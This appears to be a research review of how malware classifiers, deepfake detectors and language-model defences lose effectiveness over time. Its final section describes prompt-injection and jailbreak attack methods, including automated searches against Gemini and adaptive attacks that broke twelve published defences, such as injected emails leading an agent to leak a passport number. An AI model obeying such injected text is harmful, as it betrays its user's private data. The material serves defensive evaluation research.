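Kan and colleagues used 259,230 apps from January 2014 to December 2018, 26,387 of them malware, and kept the share of malware between 8% and 12% each month. They trained Drebin and DeepDrebin on the 2014 apps and computed F1 for each of the next 48 months. The table gives the AUT of the monthly scores for each quarter.

| Year | Classifier | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
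|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Drebin | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 2015 | DeepDrebin | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 2016 | Drebin | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 2016 | DeepDrebin | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 2017 | Drebin | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 2017 | DeepDrebin | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2018 | Drebin | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 2018 | DeepDrebin | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

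On shuffled data the same two classifiers scored 0.85 and 0.84. Roughly, the shuffled test overstated Drebin's performance by 0.10 from the start (0.85 against 0.75 in early 2015), and the later fall from 0.75 to 0.14 came from the classifier going out of date.

Drebin's score held steady for nine months, fell by a third over the next six, and later partly recovered without any update. Precision was stable for two years while recall dropped, so the early decline came almost entirely from missed malware. An operator who checked only the apps that Drebin flagged would have seen little sign of the decline.

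Pendlebury and colleagues found that the deep-learning classifier held up better than the others over two years. The four-year study does not support this, since the AUT over 48 months is 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for DeepDrebin.

The real decline may have been steeper than the table shows. Kan and colleagues dated each app by a timestamp inside its file, which records roughly when the developer built it, but an app can reach users much later. Chow and colleagues retested the same collection using the date AndroZoo found each app. The performance of all five classifiers they tried declined more through 2017 and early 2018 than it had with the build dates.

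### Windows programs and PDF files

Kan and colleagues found weaker drift in two other file types. They trained a classifier on Windows programs from the first three months of 2017 and tested it on the following 21 months, where it scored an AUT of 0.80. Its performance dropped in January 2018 and then levelled off. The dataset's creators deliberately put more elusive malware into the 2018 part, so at least some of the drop comes from a harder test rather than from a change in the malware people were encountering.

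A classifier for PDF files had an AUT of 0.97, but the test covered only ten weeks. Drebin also looked stable for its first nine months, so the PDF result is weak evidence that malicious PDFs change slowly.

The Windows result also depends on the set-up. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of Windows files but trained on a single month of data and fixed the false alarm rate at 1%. The classifier's average F1 was 0.66 without updates, against 0.91 for one retrained every month on fully labelled files. Kan and colleagues also counted a Windows file as malware only if at least 40 antivirus programs flagged it, which probably left them with the easier cases.

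### Quarantine as an alarm

Operators cannot compute a classifier's F1 score on new apps until they know which ones are malware, but they can check whether the apps resemble those the classifier was trained on. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (2020) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method for judging how unusual a new example is.

The developers first set aside a calibration set of labelled apps that the classifier did not train on. When the classifier labels a new app as malware, the software measures how poorly the app fits that label. For Drebin, a natural measure is how close the app's total weight is to the threshold. The prediction's credibility is the share of malware in the calibration set that fits the label as poorly as the new app or worse. If the calibration set has 200 malicious apps and six of them fit the label as poorly as the new app or worse, the credibility is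 3%. The software quarantines predictions whose credibility is below a chosen cutoff, and an analyst examines them.

Operators can also use the quarantine rate to detect changes in new apps without labelling them. If new apps come from the same mix as the calibration set, a cutoff of 10% should quarantine about 10% of them. If it quarantines 25% one month, the apps have probably changed.

When Kan and colleagues applied this method to the 2015–2018 apps, it raised Drebin's AUT from 0.50 to 0.54 and DeepDrebin's from 0.49 to 0.61. It also quarantined 29,391 apps for Drebin and 35,127 for DeepDrebin, or about one app in six. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can examine about 80 apps a day. At that rate, examining Drebin's quarantined apps alone would take a year of daily work. The higher scores also slightly overstate performance, since scores after rejection usually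 cover only the apps the classifier kept.

Selective methods, which pick out the apps a classifier is least certain about, work only if the classifier is unsure when it is wrong. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested sixteen combinations of a classifier and an uncertainty measure on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The 400 apps each month that the classifier was least certain about, roughly 12% of the total, contained between 17% and 31% of its errors, depending on the combination. That is better than choosing apps at random, but most errors were in predictions the classifier was fairly confident about.

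Uncertainty measures that flag likely mistakes can also go out of date. One such measure compares each app with its nearest neighbours in the training data. It rated wrong predictions as less certain than correct ones 62% of the time in the first six months, but only 48% of the time in the last six months, slightly worse than chance.

Quarantine lowered F1 on the remaining apps in nine of the sixteen combinations. F1 doesn't count harmless apps that are correctly passed, so if a classifier is least certain about the apps it flags, quarantine mostly removes malware that it had caught. Quarantine raised F1 by six or seven percentage points in all four combinations that used conformal prediction, but their F1 scores declined over time about as fast as those of the same classifiers without it.

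### Paying for labels

Labeling every new app and retraining each month raised Drebin's AUT over the four years from 0.50 to 0.79 and DeepDrebin's from 0.49 to 0.82, but it required labels for 201,490 apps. At 80 apps a day, labeling them would take about 2,500 days, and four years contain only about 1,000 working days.

Active learning reduces the amount of labelling by selecting which apps to label. Each month the classifier classifies the new apps, analysts label the ones it is least certain about, and developers add these to the training data and retrain it. With 1% of the apps labelled, about 42 a month, Drebin's AUT was 0.63. This achieved nearly half of the gain from labelling every app and took 25 days of work spread over four years.

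These simulations assume that analysts label apps correctly and immediately. In practice, antivirus verdicts can take about a year to settle, so a company using them would train on less reliable labels than the study did.

Labelling the apps a classifier is least certain about can work poorly when very few apps can be labelled. In Minnei and colleagues' Windows tests with 1% of files labelled, choosing files at random gave an F1 of 0.77, while choosing the least certain ones gave 0.68, barely better than not updating the classifier. With 10% labelled, random choice gave 0.87 and choosing the least certain files gave 0.90. A small set of uncertain files can be unrepresentative, for example because most of them are harmless or odd. BADGE, a method that looks for files that are both uncertain and different from one another, did well at both labelling levels.

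Minnei and colleagues found that retraining a classifier on its own most confident labels for new files, which avoids the cost of human labelling, was worse than not retraining. On Windows files, F1 was 0.66 without updates, 0.60 when the classifier labelled 10% of new files, and 0.56 when it labelled 80%. Its confident mistakes went back into the training data and made the next version worse. *ADAPT* (2025) reports better results from a more careful version of this method, but notes that human labels may eventually become necessary.

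In Minnei and colleagues' tests, combining self-labelling with human labelling improved on human labelling alone when analysts labelled 1% or 2% of new files, but added little when they labelled more.

Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to retrain only when a test detects drift. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) sets out to compare three schedules: never retraining, retraining at fixed intervals, and retraining when a statistical test finds that new samples differ from old ones. The triggered schedule is meant to be almost as accurate as the fixed one with less work. This depends on the test detecting the changes that matter, and the decay of uncertainty measures in Herzog and colleagues' study is a reason for caution.

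### What a retrained classifier's score describes

Once developers retrain a classifier, its score depends on the update schedule and the supply of labels as well as the starting design. A user who skips the updates should expect the score of the version that was never retrained. *DRMD* (2025) describes monthly cycles as the common choice in evaluations, so published scores are a poor guide to how well a classifier will work for a company that updates it twice a year.

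The schedule can change which classifier looks better. The table gives Kan and colleagues' AUT scores for Drebin and DeepDrebin under different labelling budgets.

| Share of new apps labelled each month | Labels over 48 months | Drebin, first 24 months | DeepDrebin, first 24 months | Drebin, 48 months | DeepDrebin, 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.609 | 0.636 | 0.496 | 0.489 |
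| 1% | 1,993 | 0.723 | 0.660 | 0.632 | 0.651 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.778 | 0.709 | 0.698 | 0.713 |
| 10% | 20,127 | 0.808 | 0.757 | 0.705 | 0.753 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.809 | 0.775 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.794 | 0.819 |

Over the first two years, DeepDrebin does better without updates, Drebin does better with any labeling budget from 1% to 25%, and the two are almost equal when analysts label everything. Over four years, DeepDrebin does better at every budget above zero. A researcher could therefore make either classifier look better by choosing the budget and the period. Comparing one classifier at 10% with the other at 1% would be even worse, since the extra labels might account for the whole difference.

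A comparison between two classifiers is fair only if both get the same number of labels on the same dates. Even then, their retraining schedules may differ in less obvious ways. In Herzog and colleagues' study, every classifier got 400 labels a month, but some retrained on all the labels collected so far and others on at most the latest 5,000.

Comparing a classifier with its own past is also misleading, because it can hide the benefit of updates. Drebin's AUT over four years was 0.794 with full monthly retraining and would have been 0.496 without updates. This benefit doesn't show when the retrained classifier's four-year AUT is compared only with its AUT over the first two years, which was 0.808. As in the four-cell comparison, testers need a snapshot of the old version so that they can run both versions on the next month's apps, which neither has trained on. The same precaution applies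 when developers retrain language models on known attacks.

F1 can also stay level while the mix of errors changes. Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in Drebin's training data from about 10% to 55% by leaving out harmless apps, which needs no new labels. Over the four years, the number of missed malicious apps fell from 13,251 to 10,409, but false alarms rose from 3,201 to 12,053. The AUT only rose from 0.50 to 0.51. It makes more sense to compare versions at the same false alarm rate, as Minnei and colleagues did.

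### Lucky years

The choice of training year can also reverse a ranking, even without retraining. Chow and colleagues trained classifiers on one year of apps from Kan and colleagues' collection, tested them on the next year's apps, then repeated this with both years moved forward by one.

| Trained on | Tested on | Drebin, AUT | DeepDrebin, AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2015 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 2015 | 2016 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
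| 2016 | 2017 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Drebin and DeepDrebin each score higher on two of the splits, so the winner depends on the split. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and recommend reporting the average AUT over all the splits and its standard deviation. Drebin averages 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and DeepDrebin averages 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.11. The averages are too close to separate the two, but Drebin was more consistent.

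Testing on several collections of apps is another safeguard. *CITADEL* (2025) uses four, from different periods between 2012 and 2025. Chow and colleagues found that two widely used collections from the same years gave very different results, though both follow the three TESSERACT rules. HCC, the strongest of their five classifiers, had an average AUT of 0.90 on one collection, APIGraph, and 0.71 on the other.

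### Recent apps

Newer apps have not been easier to classify. Chow and colleagues collected 159,839 apps published on Google Play from 2021 to 2023, following their own stricter advice about dates and stores. Drebin's AUT was 0.57 when they trained it on apps from 2021 and tested it on apps from 2022, and 0.49 a year later. DeepDrebin's AUT fell from 0.58 to 0.36. HCC scored highest in the first test, and MalScan, which analyses the pattern of function calls in an app, scored highest in the second.

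*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain et al., 2025) followed the decline for longer, using more than a million apps from 2013 to 2025. A standard classifier trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 missed about 2% of malware from the same period, 51% from 2016 and 2017, and 64% from 2018 to 2025. About 37% of the apps are malware, an unrealistically high share that inflates F1 but does not affect the percentage of malware missed.

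Monthly updates do not always prevent classifiers from getting worse. In Herzog and colleagues' study, every classifier received 400 new labels a month, but each still lost between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points of F1 per month over the 30 months. The best average F1 was only 44%. On older collections of apps, the classifiers they tested mostly held steady or improved with the same number of labels. Part of this difference may come from how the collections were built. In APIGraph, where scores hardly changed, nearly all the harmless apps came from Google Play and most of the malware from VirusShare, a malware archive, which probably makes the two easier to tell apart.

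## Deepfake detectors

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to pass for real, for example by swapping a face, cloning a voice or generating a whole scene. Detectors learn from real and fake examples and, like malware classifiers, go out of date. Malware authors profit from getting past detectors, but the companies that build image and video generators mostly want their output to look better to customers. As they improve it, they remove flaws that detectors relied on, usually without meaning to.

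### Two traces that faded

Early deepfake faces blinked unnaturally, probably because generators learned from photographs, which seldom show closed eyes. Researchers built detectors that checked for unnatural blinking. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc et al., 2025) reports that more advanced generators have largely overcome the problem.

Many generators leave another trace, invisible to the eye, because they build a small image and then enlarge it. The simplest way to enlarge it is to copy each pixel into a two-by-two block, which makes the pixels in a block identical. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph nearly always differ a little. Generators use subtler methods, but these also leave a statistical link between neighbouring pixels, which a detector called NPR looks for. NPR was almost perfect on its developers' test images, but when *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and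 colleagues, 2026) tested it on images made by 26 generators from 2025 and 2026, it caught 5.4% of the fakes.

Newer generators may leave a weaker link between pixels, but Ding and colleagues also resaved every image as a JPEG, and compression can weaken that link too. NPR reached 70.5% accuracy after they retrained it on the new images, half of which were fake, so some signal survived.

Like Drebin's early decline, this one would be hard for a user to notice, because the outdated NPR still passed 98% of real photographs.

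### The falls on Deepfake-Eval-2024

The usual score for a detector is AUC (not the AUT of the previous section), the probability that the detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of media that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. Most came through TrueMedia.org, a free non-profit site where journalists, and later the public, could submit suspicious files. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. It covers 52 languages, though nearly 79% of it is in English. Seven people labelled the items by tracing original sources and looking for signs of AI, and discarded those they could not classify.

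Chandra and colleagues tested nine open-source detectors, three for each medium, and 22 commercial models from seven companies. The table shows the open-source detectors' average scores.

| Medium | Detectors | AUC on older test data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT, FTCN, Styleflow | 0.93 | 0.55 | 41% |
| Audio | AASIST, RawNet2, P3 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 48% |
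| Images | UFD, DistilDIRE, NPR | 0.97 | 0.54 | 45% |

The study reports relative falls of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The image average, for example, dropped by 0.43, which is 45% of 0.97. The individual scores support the audio and image figures but give a 41% fall for video.

Even the relative falls in AUC understate the loss, because a detector that guesses at random still has an AUC of 0.5. The detectors lost 89% of their advantage over chance on video, 97% on audio and 92% on images.

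### Fine-tuned models, commercial products and people

Chandra and colleagues then fine-tuned the open-source detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the other 40%. The table gives the best accuracy in each group.

| Medium | Open-source, as published | Open-source, fine-tuned | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 60% | 75% | 78% |
| Audio | 48% | 86% | 89% |
| Images | 63% | 63% or 69% | 82% or 86% |

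The study gives conflicting figures for images, so the table shows both. Commercial products stayed ahead, but fine-tuning cut their lead to three points on video and audio. The audio figures probably overstate how well the commercial products perform, because the labellers sometimes relied partly on commercial detectors to decide whether a recording was fake.

Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts would reach at least 90% accuracy. They infer this from the team leader's review of a tenth of the labels, in which the leader disagreed with fewer than 10%. This measures how consistent the analysts were rather than how often they were right. Analysts could also search for the original source, while the detectors had only the file.

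A follow-up study soon challenged the result for images. Chandra and colleagues had fine-tuned UFD, which adds a single trainable layer to a general-purpose image model, and the fine-tuned detector labelled every image fake. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) used the same simple approach but retrained the whole image model and tuned the settings more carefully. On the same 60/40 split, this detector scored 81%, compared with 61% for answering "fake" every time. The low scores for fine-tuned image detectors were therefore misleading from the start.

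Castaneda and colleagues compare their model's score of 81% with 82% for the leading commercial model. On 789 test images, chance alone shifts such a score by about 1.4 points, so the one-point gap means little. However, their model had trained on other images from the same collection, whereas the commercial vendors had no access to that collection. If 86% is the right figure for the best commercial model, the gap is five points.

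### Why a fine-tuned detector needs new test data

Choosing the best of many versions inflates a score, as Castaneda and colleagues' tuning shows. They compared 54 combinations of model, starting weights and settings on 116 images they had set aside. The best versions of their three models scored 84.6%, 83.8% and 81.2% on those images, but 81%, 81% and 79% on the 789 test images. Scores based on 116 images are noisy, so the highest of many is usually partly luck.

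The result on the 789 images was fairer because nobody had used them to choose a version. But if another team sees the 81% and adjusts its model until the model scores 83% on the same images, that score will be too high in the same way.

Even if the 40% is left untouched, it comes from the same months, websites and generators as the 60%, so it has the same weakness as a shuffled malware test. Predicting a detector's performance a year later requires collecting new fakes. Chandra and colleagues restrict access to their collection until May 2027, when they expect generators to be far more advanced than those it covers.

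### Newer generators or a different kind of media?

The older benchmarks differ from Deepfake-Eval-2024 in more than the age of their fakes. Many contain staged clips or speech in one language, while Deepfake-Eval-2024 contains compressed, edited and captioned posts from around the world. People also submitted items they found hard to judge, so the collection is probably harder than a random sample of what circulates online.

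Compression alone can make deepfake detectors much less reliable. In *AdaptPrompt* (2025), moderate JPEG compression reduced a detector's average precision, a score on which 100% is perfect, to between 80% and 89%, and heavier compression reduced it to between 68% and 77%. Chandra and colleagues found that language and editing also matter. Fine-tuned audio detectors were about 7% less accurate on languages other than English and 18% less accurate on clips with background music.

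Two of the open-source video detectors were also 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, the newer type of generator. After fine-tuning on data that included such videos, the gap shrank to about 5%.

Newer generators and compression by social networks probably both lowered detectors' performance on Deepfake-Eval-2024, but the benchmark cannot show how much each contributed. The distinction matters because only newer generators make an older benchmark out of date. Social networks were already compressing videos in 2019, so a benchmark of clean files was a poor guide to detection on social media even when it was new.

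### How to separate the two

Researchers could make matching fakes from the same real footage with old and new generators, then test detectors on every file before and after it is uploaded to a social network and downloaded again. The AUC scores here are invented.

| | Clean files | Files from a social network |
|---|---|---|
| **Old generators** | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| **New generators** | 0.75 | 0.58 |

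Detector performance falls by 0.39 between clean old fakes and new fakes from a social network. The other two cells divide this fall into 0.17 from the change of domain and 0.22 from the newer generators. Time-ordered splits, which Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) apply to 36 image generators in *AI-GenBench*, do not by themselves separate these two effects.

Richings and colleagues tested detectors on two versions of DeepSpeak, a collection of webcam videos, the first from August 2024 and the second from April 2025. A detector trained on the first version had an AUC of 0.997 on that version and 0.902 on the second, and the share of fakes it caught fell from 99% to 64%. A detector trained on the second version also did worse on the other one. Its AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.945, and it mistook about a quarter of the first version's real videos for fakes. Some of the loss therefore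 comes from any change of dataset, but the larger drop on newer fakes is better evidence that detectors become outdated.

The fall is a poor measure of the rate of decay, though Richings and colleagues attribute it to about six months of progress. About half the fakes in the second version are avatar videos, which animate a single photograph, and the first version has none. The second version also uses SimSwap, a face-swapping method published in 2020, the same year as one of the methods in the first version.

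### Results from 2026

Of the tests on new generators, *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) matches its real and generated clips most carefully. A model described 271 real clips of people speaking, and seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 made new clips from the descriptions. All the clips have the same length, resolution and video format. Nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of face manipulations from 2019, had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.94 on another set of manipulated faces, but between 0.44 and 0.70 on DF26. One likely reason is that a pasted face can leave a seam where it meets the head, which a fully generated scene lacks.

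The scores for individual generators are better evidence, because subject matter and format barely vary between them. The detector PwTF-DVD had an AUC of 0.93 on text-to-video clips from Wan 2.2 but 0.57 on those from HunyuanVideo 1.5. A change of generator can therefore reduce a detector's performance to close to chance, even when compression and language stay the same.

Newer generators are not always harder to detect. Another detector, GenD-PE, scored 0.59 on Wan 2.2 and 0.88 on Wan 2.6, which came out five months later. DF26 has no matching videos from old generators, so it cannot measure how much harder detection has become since 2019.

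Training on newer fakes did not always help. GenD-PE averaged 0.76 when Shykula and colleagues trained it on FaceForensics++, 0.82 when they trained it on HunyuanVideo clips, and 0.72 when they used clips from LTX 2.3.

Volunteers, mostly students, recognised 53% of the DF26 fakes, compared with 75% and 70% in two older collections. When LTX 2.3 animated the first frame of a real video, they called the result fake 25% of the time, about as often as they called real clips fake (24%). Three detectors had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on videos from the same generator, so the detectors must have used traces that people could not see.

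For images, Ding and colleagues tested 15 published detectors on a balanced set, and the best was right 55% of the time. Retraining on 5% of the images changed the ranking. AIDE rose from 50% to 87%, while FreqNet, which had led before retraining, reached only 67%. The retrained detectors had seen examples from all 26 generators, so their higher scores are weak evidence of how well they would detect images from a new one.

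The decline is smaller for detectors trained on more suitable data. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tests five detectors, all trained on the same data, on 33 generators, 14 of them released after December 2024. It gives each detector's average AUC on all 33 and on the newer 14, from which the average on the other 19 can be calculated. One detector did slightly better on the newer generators than on the other 19, and the other four scored 3 to 10 points lower out of 100.

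Operators may be able to spot a decline in a detector's performance without labelled examples. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, found that detectors gave less decisive scores on generators whose fakes they detected poorly. This signal worked on batches of fakes from a known source, which a social network would seldom have.

BitMind, a company that sells deepfake detection, continually retrains its system on new fakes. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026), written by BitMind employees, compares old and new snapshots of the system on the same files. Between November and April, the AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 on images and from 0.864 to 0.936 on video. The test files came from generators absent from the old version's training data but that may have been in the new version's, so the gain shows that updating helps, not that the system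 can handle future generators.

On the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos, the April snapshot had an AUC of 0.822, slightly above the 0.79 of the best commercial model in 2024. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of real videos, it caught only 24% of the fakes. If a social network used it at that threshold to check a million videos, 1% of them fake, the snapshot would catch 2,400 of the 10,000 fakes and flag 9,900 real videos, so about four in five flagged videos would be real.

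## Language-model defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks

A language model receives its instructions and the data it works on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An AI agent that reads an instruction hidden in an email may obey the attacker instead of its user, for example by forwarding the user's private messages to a stranger. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request to get help that the model's makers trained it to refuse, such as directions for making a weapon.

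A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, but refusal is a poor defence against prompt injection because the user still needs the original task done, such as summarising an email that contains the injected instructions. Developers therefore measure how many ordinary tasks a defended model completes as well as how many attacks succeed.

People who attack language models do so deliberately, whereas the makers of image generators mostly defeat deepfake detectors by accident. Attackers can try an attack, read the model's reply and revise the attack within seconds, so a test's result depends heavily on how hard the testers searched for attacks.

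### How Google DeepMind attacked Gemini

In May 2025 Shi and colleagues published the tests that Google DeepMind runs on its Gemini models. Each test gave the model a simulated conversation containing a private detail, such as the user's passport number. The user then asked for a summary of an email or calendar invitation that contained the attack. The attack succeeded only if the model called the function for sending email or editing the event and included the correct private detail in the call. Writing out the call as text did not count.

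The attacker knew neither the detail nor the earlier conversation, so one attack text had to work across many conversations. For each scenario the researchers wrote 2,000 prompts, developed attacks on some of them and measured success on 500 others. The published success rate is for the best text each search method found. Choosing this text by its score on the test conversations inflates the rate, but each method produced fewer than 20 candidates, so the inflation is probably a few percentage points at most.

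Three automated methods searched for attacks. In Actor-Critic, one model writes attacks and another suggests improvements, guided by how likely the target is to make the call the attacker wants. Beam Search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that raise that likelihood. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses only the target's replies, trying several rewrites at each step and dropping the weak ones.

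In each of the 12 scenarios, at least one attack method succeeded more than 70% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with no defences. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to find. Google's products put further safeguards around the model, so these rates overstate the risk to their users.

### Training Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked

Google DeepMind then used successful attacks to train Gemini 2.5. A fourth method, Linear Generation, rewrote the attacks from the other three into many thousands of variants in different styles and settings. To get examples of good behaviour, the researchers ran the attacks again with a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. They fine-tuned the model on the replies that ignored the attacker and still did what the user had asked. The training included attacks that misused the email function, but the researchers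 held back the calendar function for testing.

The researchers first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0 and involving five tools absent from training. They then searched for new attacks on Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rates for both tests, using the best method for the new attacks, which was TAP in every case.

| | Attacks optimised against 2.0 | New search, calendar | New search, email |
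|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.0** | 92% | 100% | 99.8% |
| **Gemini 2.5** | 18% | 94.6% | 53.6% |
| **Fall, in percentage points** | 74 | 5.4 | 46.2 |

The columns cover different prompts. The 1,799 prompts mixed five tools and three kinds of private detail, while each new search covered one function and passport numbers only, so some of the gap between 18% and 94.6% may come from the choice of scenario. Running old and new attacks on the same scenario would show how much. Even so, the 18% result gave no sign that one search could still break the calendar scenario almost every time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that, without the new searches, they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

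Part of the gain was real. The best attack on the email scenario worked about half as often as before, and Beam Search's success rate fell from 98.6% to zero in the calendar scenario and from 74.8% to 4.2% in the email one. Averaged over the three methods and both scenarios, success fell by 47 percentage points. That average overstates the protection, though, because an attacker would use whichever method works best.

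The comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable in many other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that its skill at following instructions helped the attackers. A fair test would need a copy of Gemini 2.5 without the attack training. The held-back calendar function gives mixed evidence about whether the training's benefit carried over to new tools. TAP's success fell far less there than in the email scenario, but Actor-Critic's fell more.

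Adding a single warning after the untrusted text reduced attack success more than the training did. TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 in the calendar scenario was 10.8% with the warning alone and 6.2% with both the warning and the training. But a model that never reveals private information can't help a user who wants it to send a passport number to a travel agent, and the warning may be unusually well suited to this simple test.

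### When recycled attacks beat adapted ones

Shi and colleagues also tested eight added defences on Gemini 2.0, first with attacks developed against the undefended model and then with attacks adapted to each defence. The table gives the highest success rate any of the three methods reached in the calendar scenario.

| Defence | Recycled attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
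| Markers throughout the untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning after the untrusted text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for improbable strings of text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Model checks for an attack itself | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier reads untrusted text and reply | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier reads user's request and reply | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adapted attacks did better than recycled ones against six of the eight defences. When each method is counted separately, the recycled attack did better in eight of the 24 comparisons. Testers who ran only adapted attacks would have estimated the success rate against the first classifier at about 15%, but a recycled attack got past it 68% of the time.

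An attacker who knows about a defence can always reuse an old attack, so a defence cannot really be stronger against adapted attacks than against recycled ones. In those eight cases, the search missed an attack that already existed.

### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) tested 12 defences published by others, whereas Google tested its own model. The paper used four kinds of attack. Gradient methods use a model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to a text will help an attack succeed. Reinforcement learning trains a model to write attacks by rewarding it for successes. Search methods keep a pool of attacks and have a model propose variations on the better ones. The fourth kind was attacks written by people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition.

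For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they expected to work best, and they checked apparent successes by hand in case the attack had only fooled the automatic scorer. They followed each defence's original test, so readers cannot use the results to rank the defences.

Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, rearrange the prompt to keep the model's attention on the user's request. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The search also got past three of four malicious-text filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office messages, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block harmless messages.

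MELON is a defence that relies on attackers not knowing how it works. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request swapped for a different one. If the agent takes the same action, the instruction must have come from the untrusted text. A search for attacks that was given no information about this method still succeeded 76% of the time on one model, and a search given full details reached 95%.

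Those two figures correspond to two meanings of "adaptive" that *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates. An "iterative-adaptive" attacker learns from repeated attempts, and a "defence-adaptive" attacker knows how the defence works. Test reports often use "adaptive" for both, so a reader who sees "we ran adaptive attacks" should ask which kind.

In a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants succeeded in all. This comparison somewhat favours the people, because a scenario counted as a success if any of the hundreds of participants succeeded, and together they had many chances.

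### Does training on known attacks help?

Three of the 12 defences, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on attacks, as Google did with Gemini 2.5. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks for agents, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. They also reached 100% against Circuit Breakers and succeeded in every case they tried against StruQ.

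They point out that image classifiers had the same problem years earlier. Training on a fixed collection of attacks protected a classifier against those attacks and little else. Training worked better when developers searched for new attacks on the current version at every step, but it still protected only against the kind of attack they searched for.

Training on a larger collection of successful attacks can even produce a weaker defence. He et al. ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, then trained a copy of the model on each attacker's successes. PISmith had broken 68.75% of the practice tasks and RL-Hammer 33.39%. But when the researchers attacked both copies with three methods that neither had seen, the most successful method broke the PISmith copy 47.5% of the time and the RL-Hammer copy 27.5%.

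The likely reason is that an attacker rewarded only for success finds one trick and repeats it in different words, so PISmith's 7,132 successful attacks may have contained few distinct ideas. But the evidence is fairly weak. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) points out that the percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, all chosen because an unprotected model had failed them. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 15. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

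PIPETTE, a system built by He and colleagues, gives its attacker an extra reward for trying a technique it has not used before. Models trained on its attacks resisted nearly all fixed attacks, and attackers who revised their attempts about 250 times succeeded in at most 10% of cases. The small model completed 65% of ordinary tasks after this training, against 62% before. These results come from the developers' own tests, as did the near-zero results for the 12 defences, but He and colleagues did include attackers who could revise their attempts.

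OpenAI has gone further by training the attacker and defender together. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that improves by playing against models that are learning to resist it. OpenAI used it to harden GPT-5.6. The developers state that GPT-Red has had less practice with images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, so GPT-5.6's resistance to prompt injection is weak evidence that it would resist those kinds of attack.

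### Would real attackers try this hard?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power and say they did not try to measure how difficult each defence is to break. Their success rates therefore overstate the risk from people who only copy published attacks. The researchers still consider the filters useful for stopping some of these attacks.

Evidence also suggests that attacks do not transfer easily between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts on 13 leading models. None of the 95 published attacks that had worked on Qwen, a freely downloadable model, worked on any of the closed commercial models. An attacker therefore cannot count on developing attacks privately on a free model and then using them against a commercial one. Hofer,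 Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, also mention significant barriers to transfer between freely downloadable and closed models.

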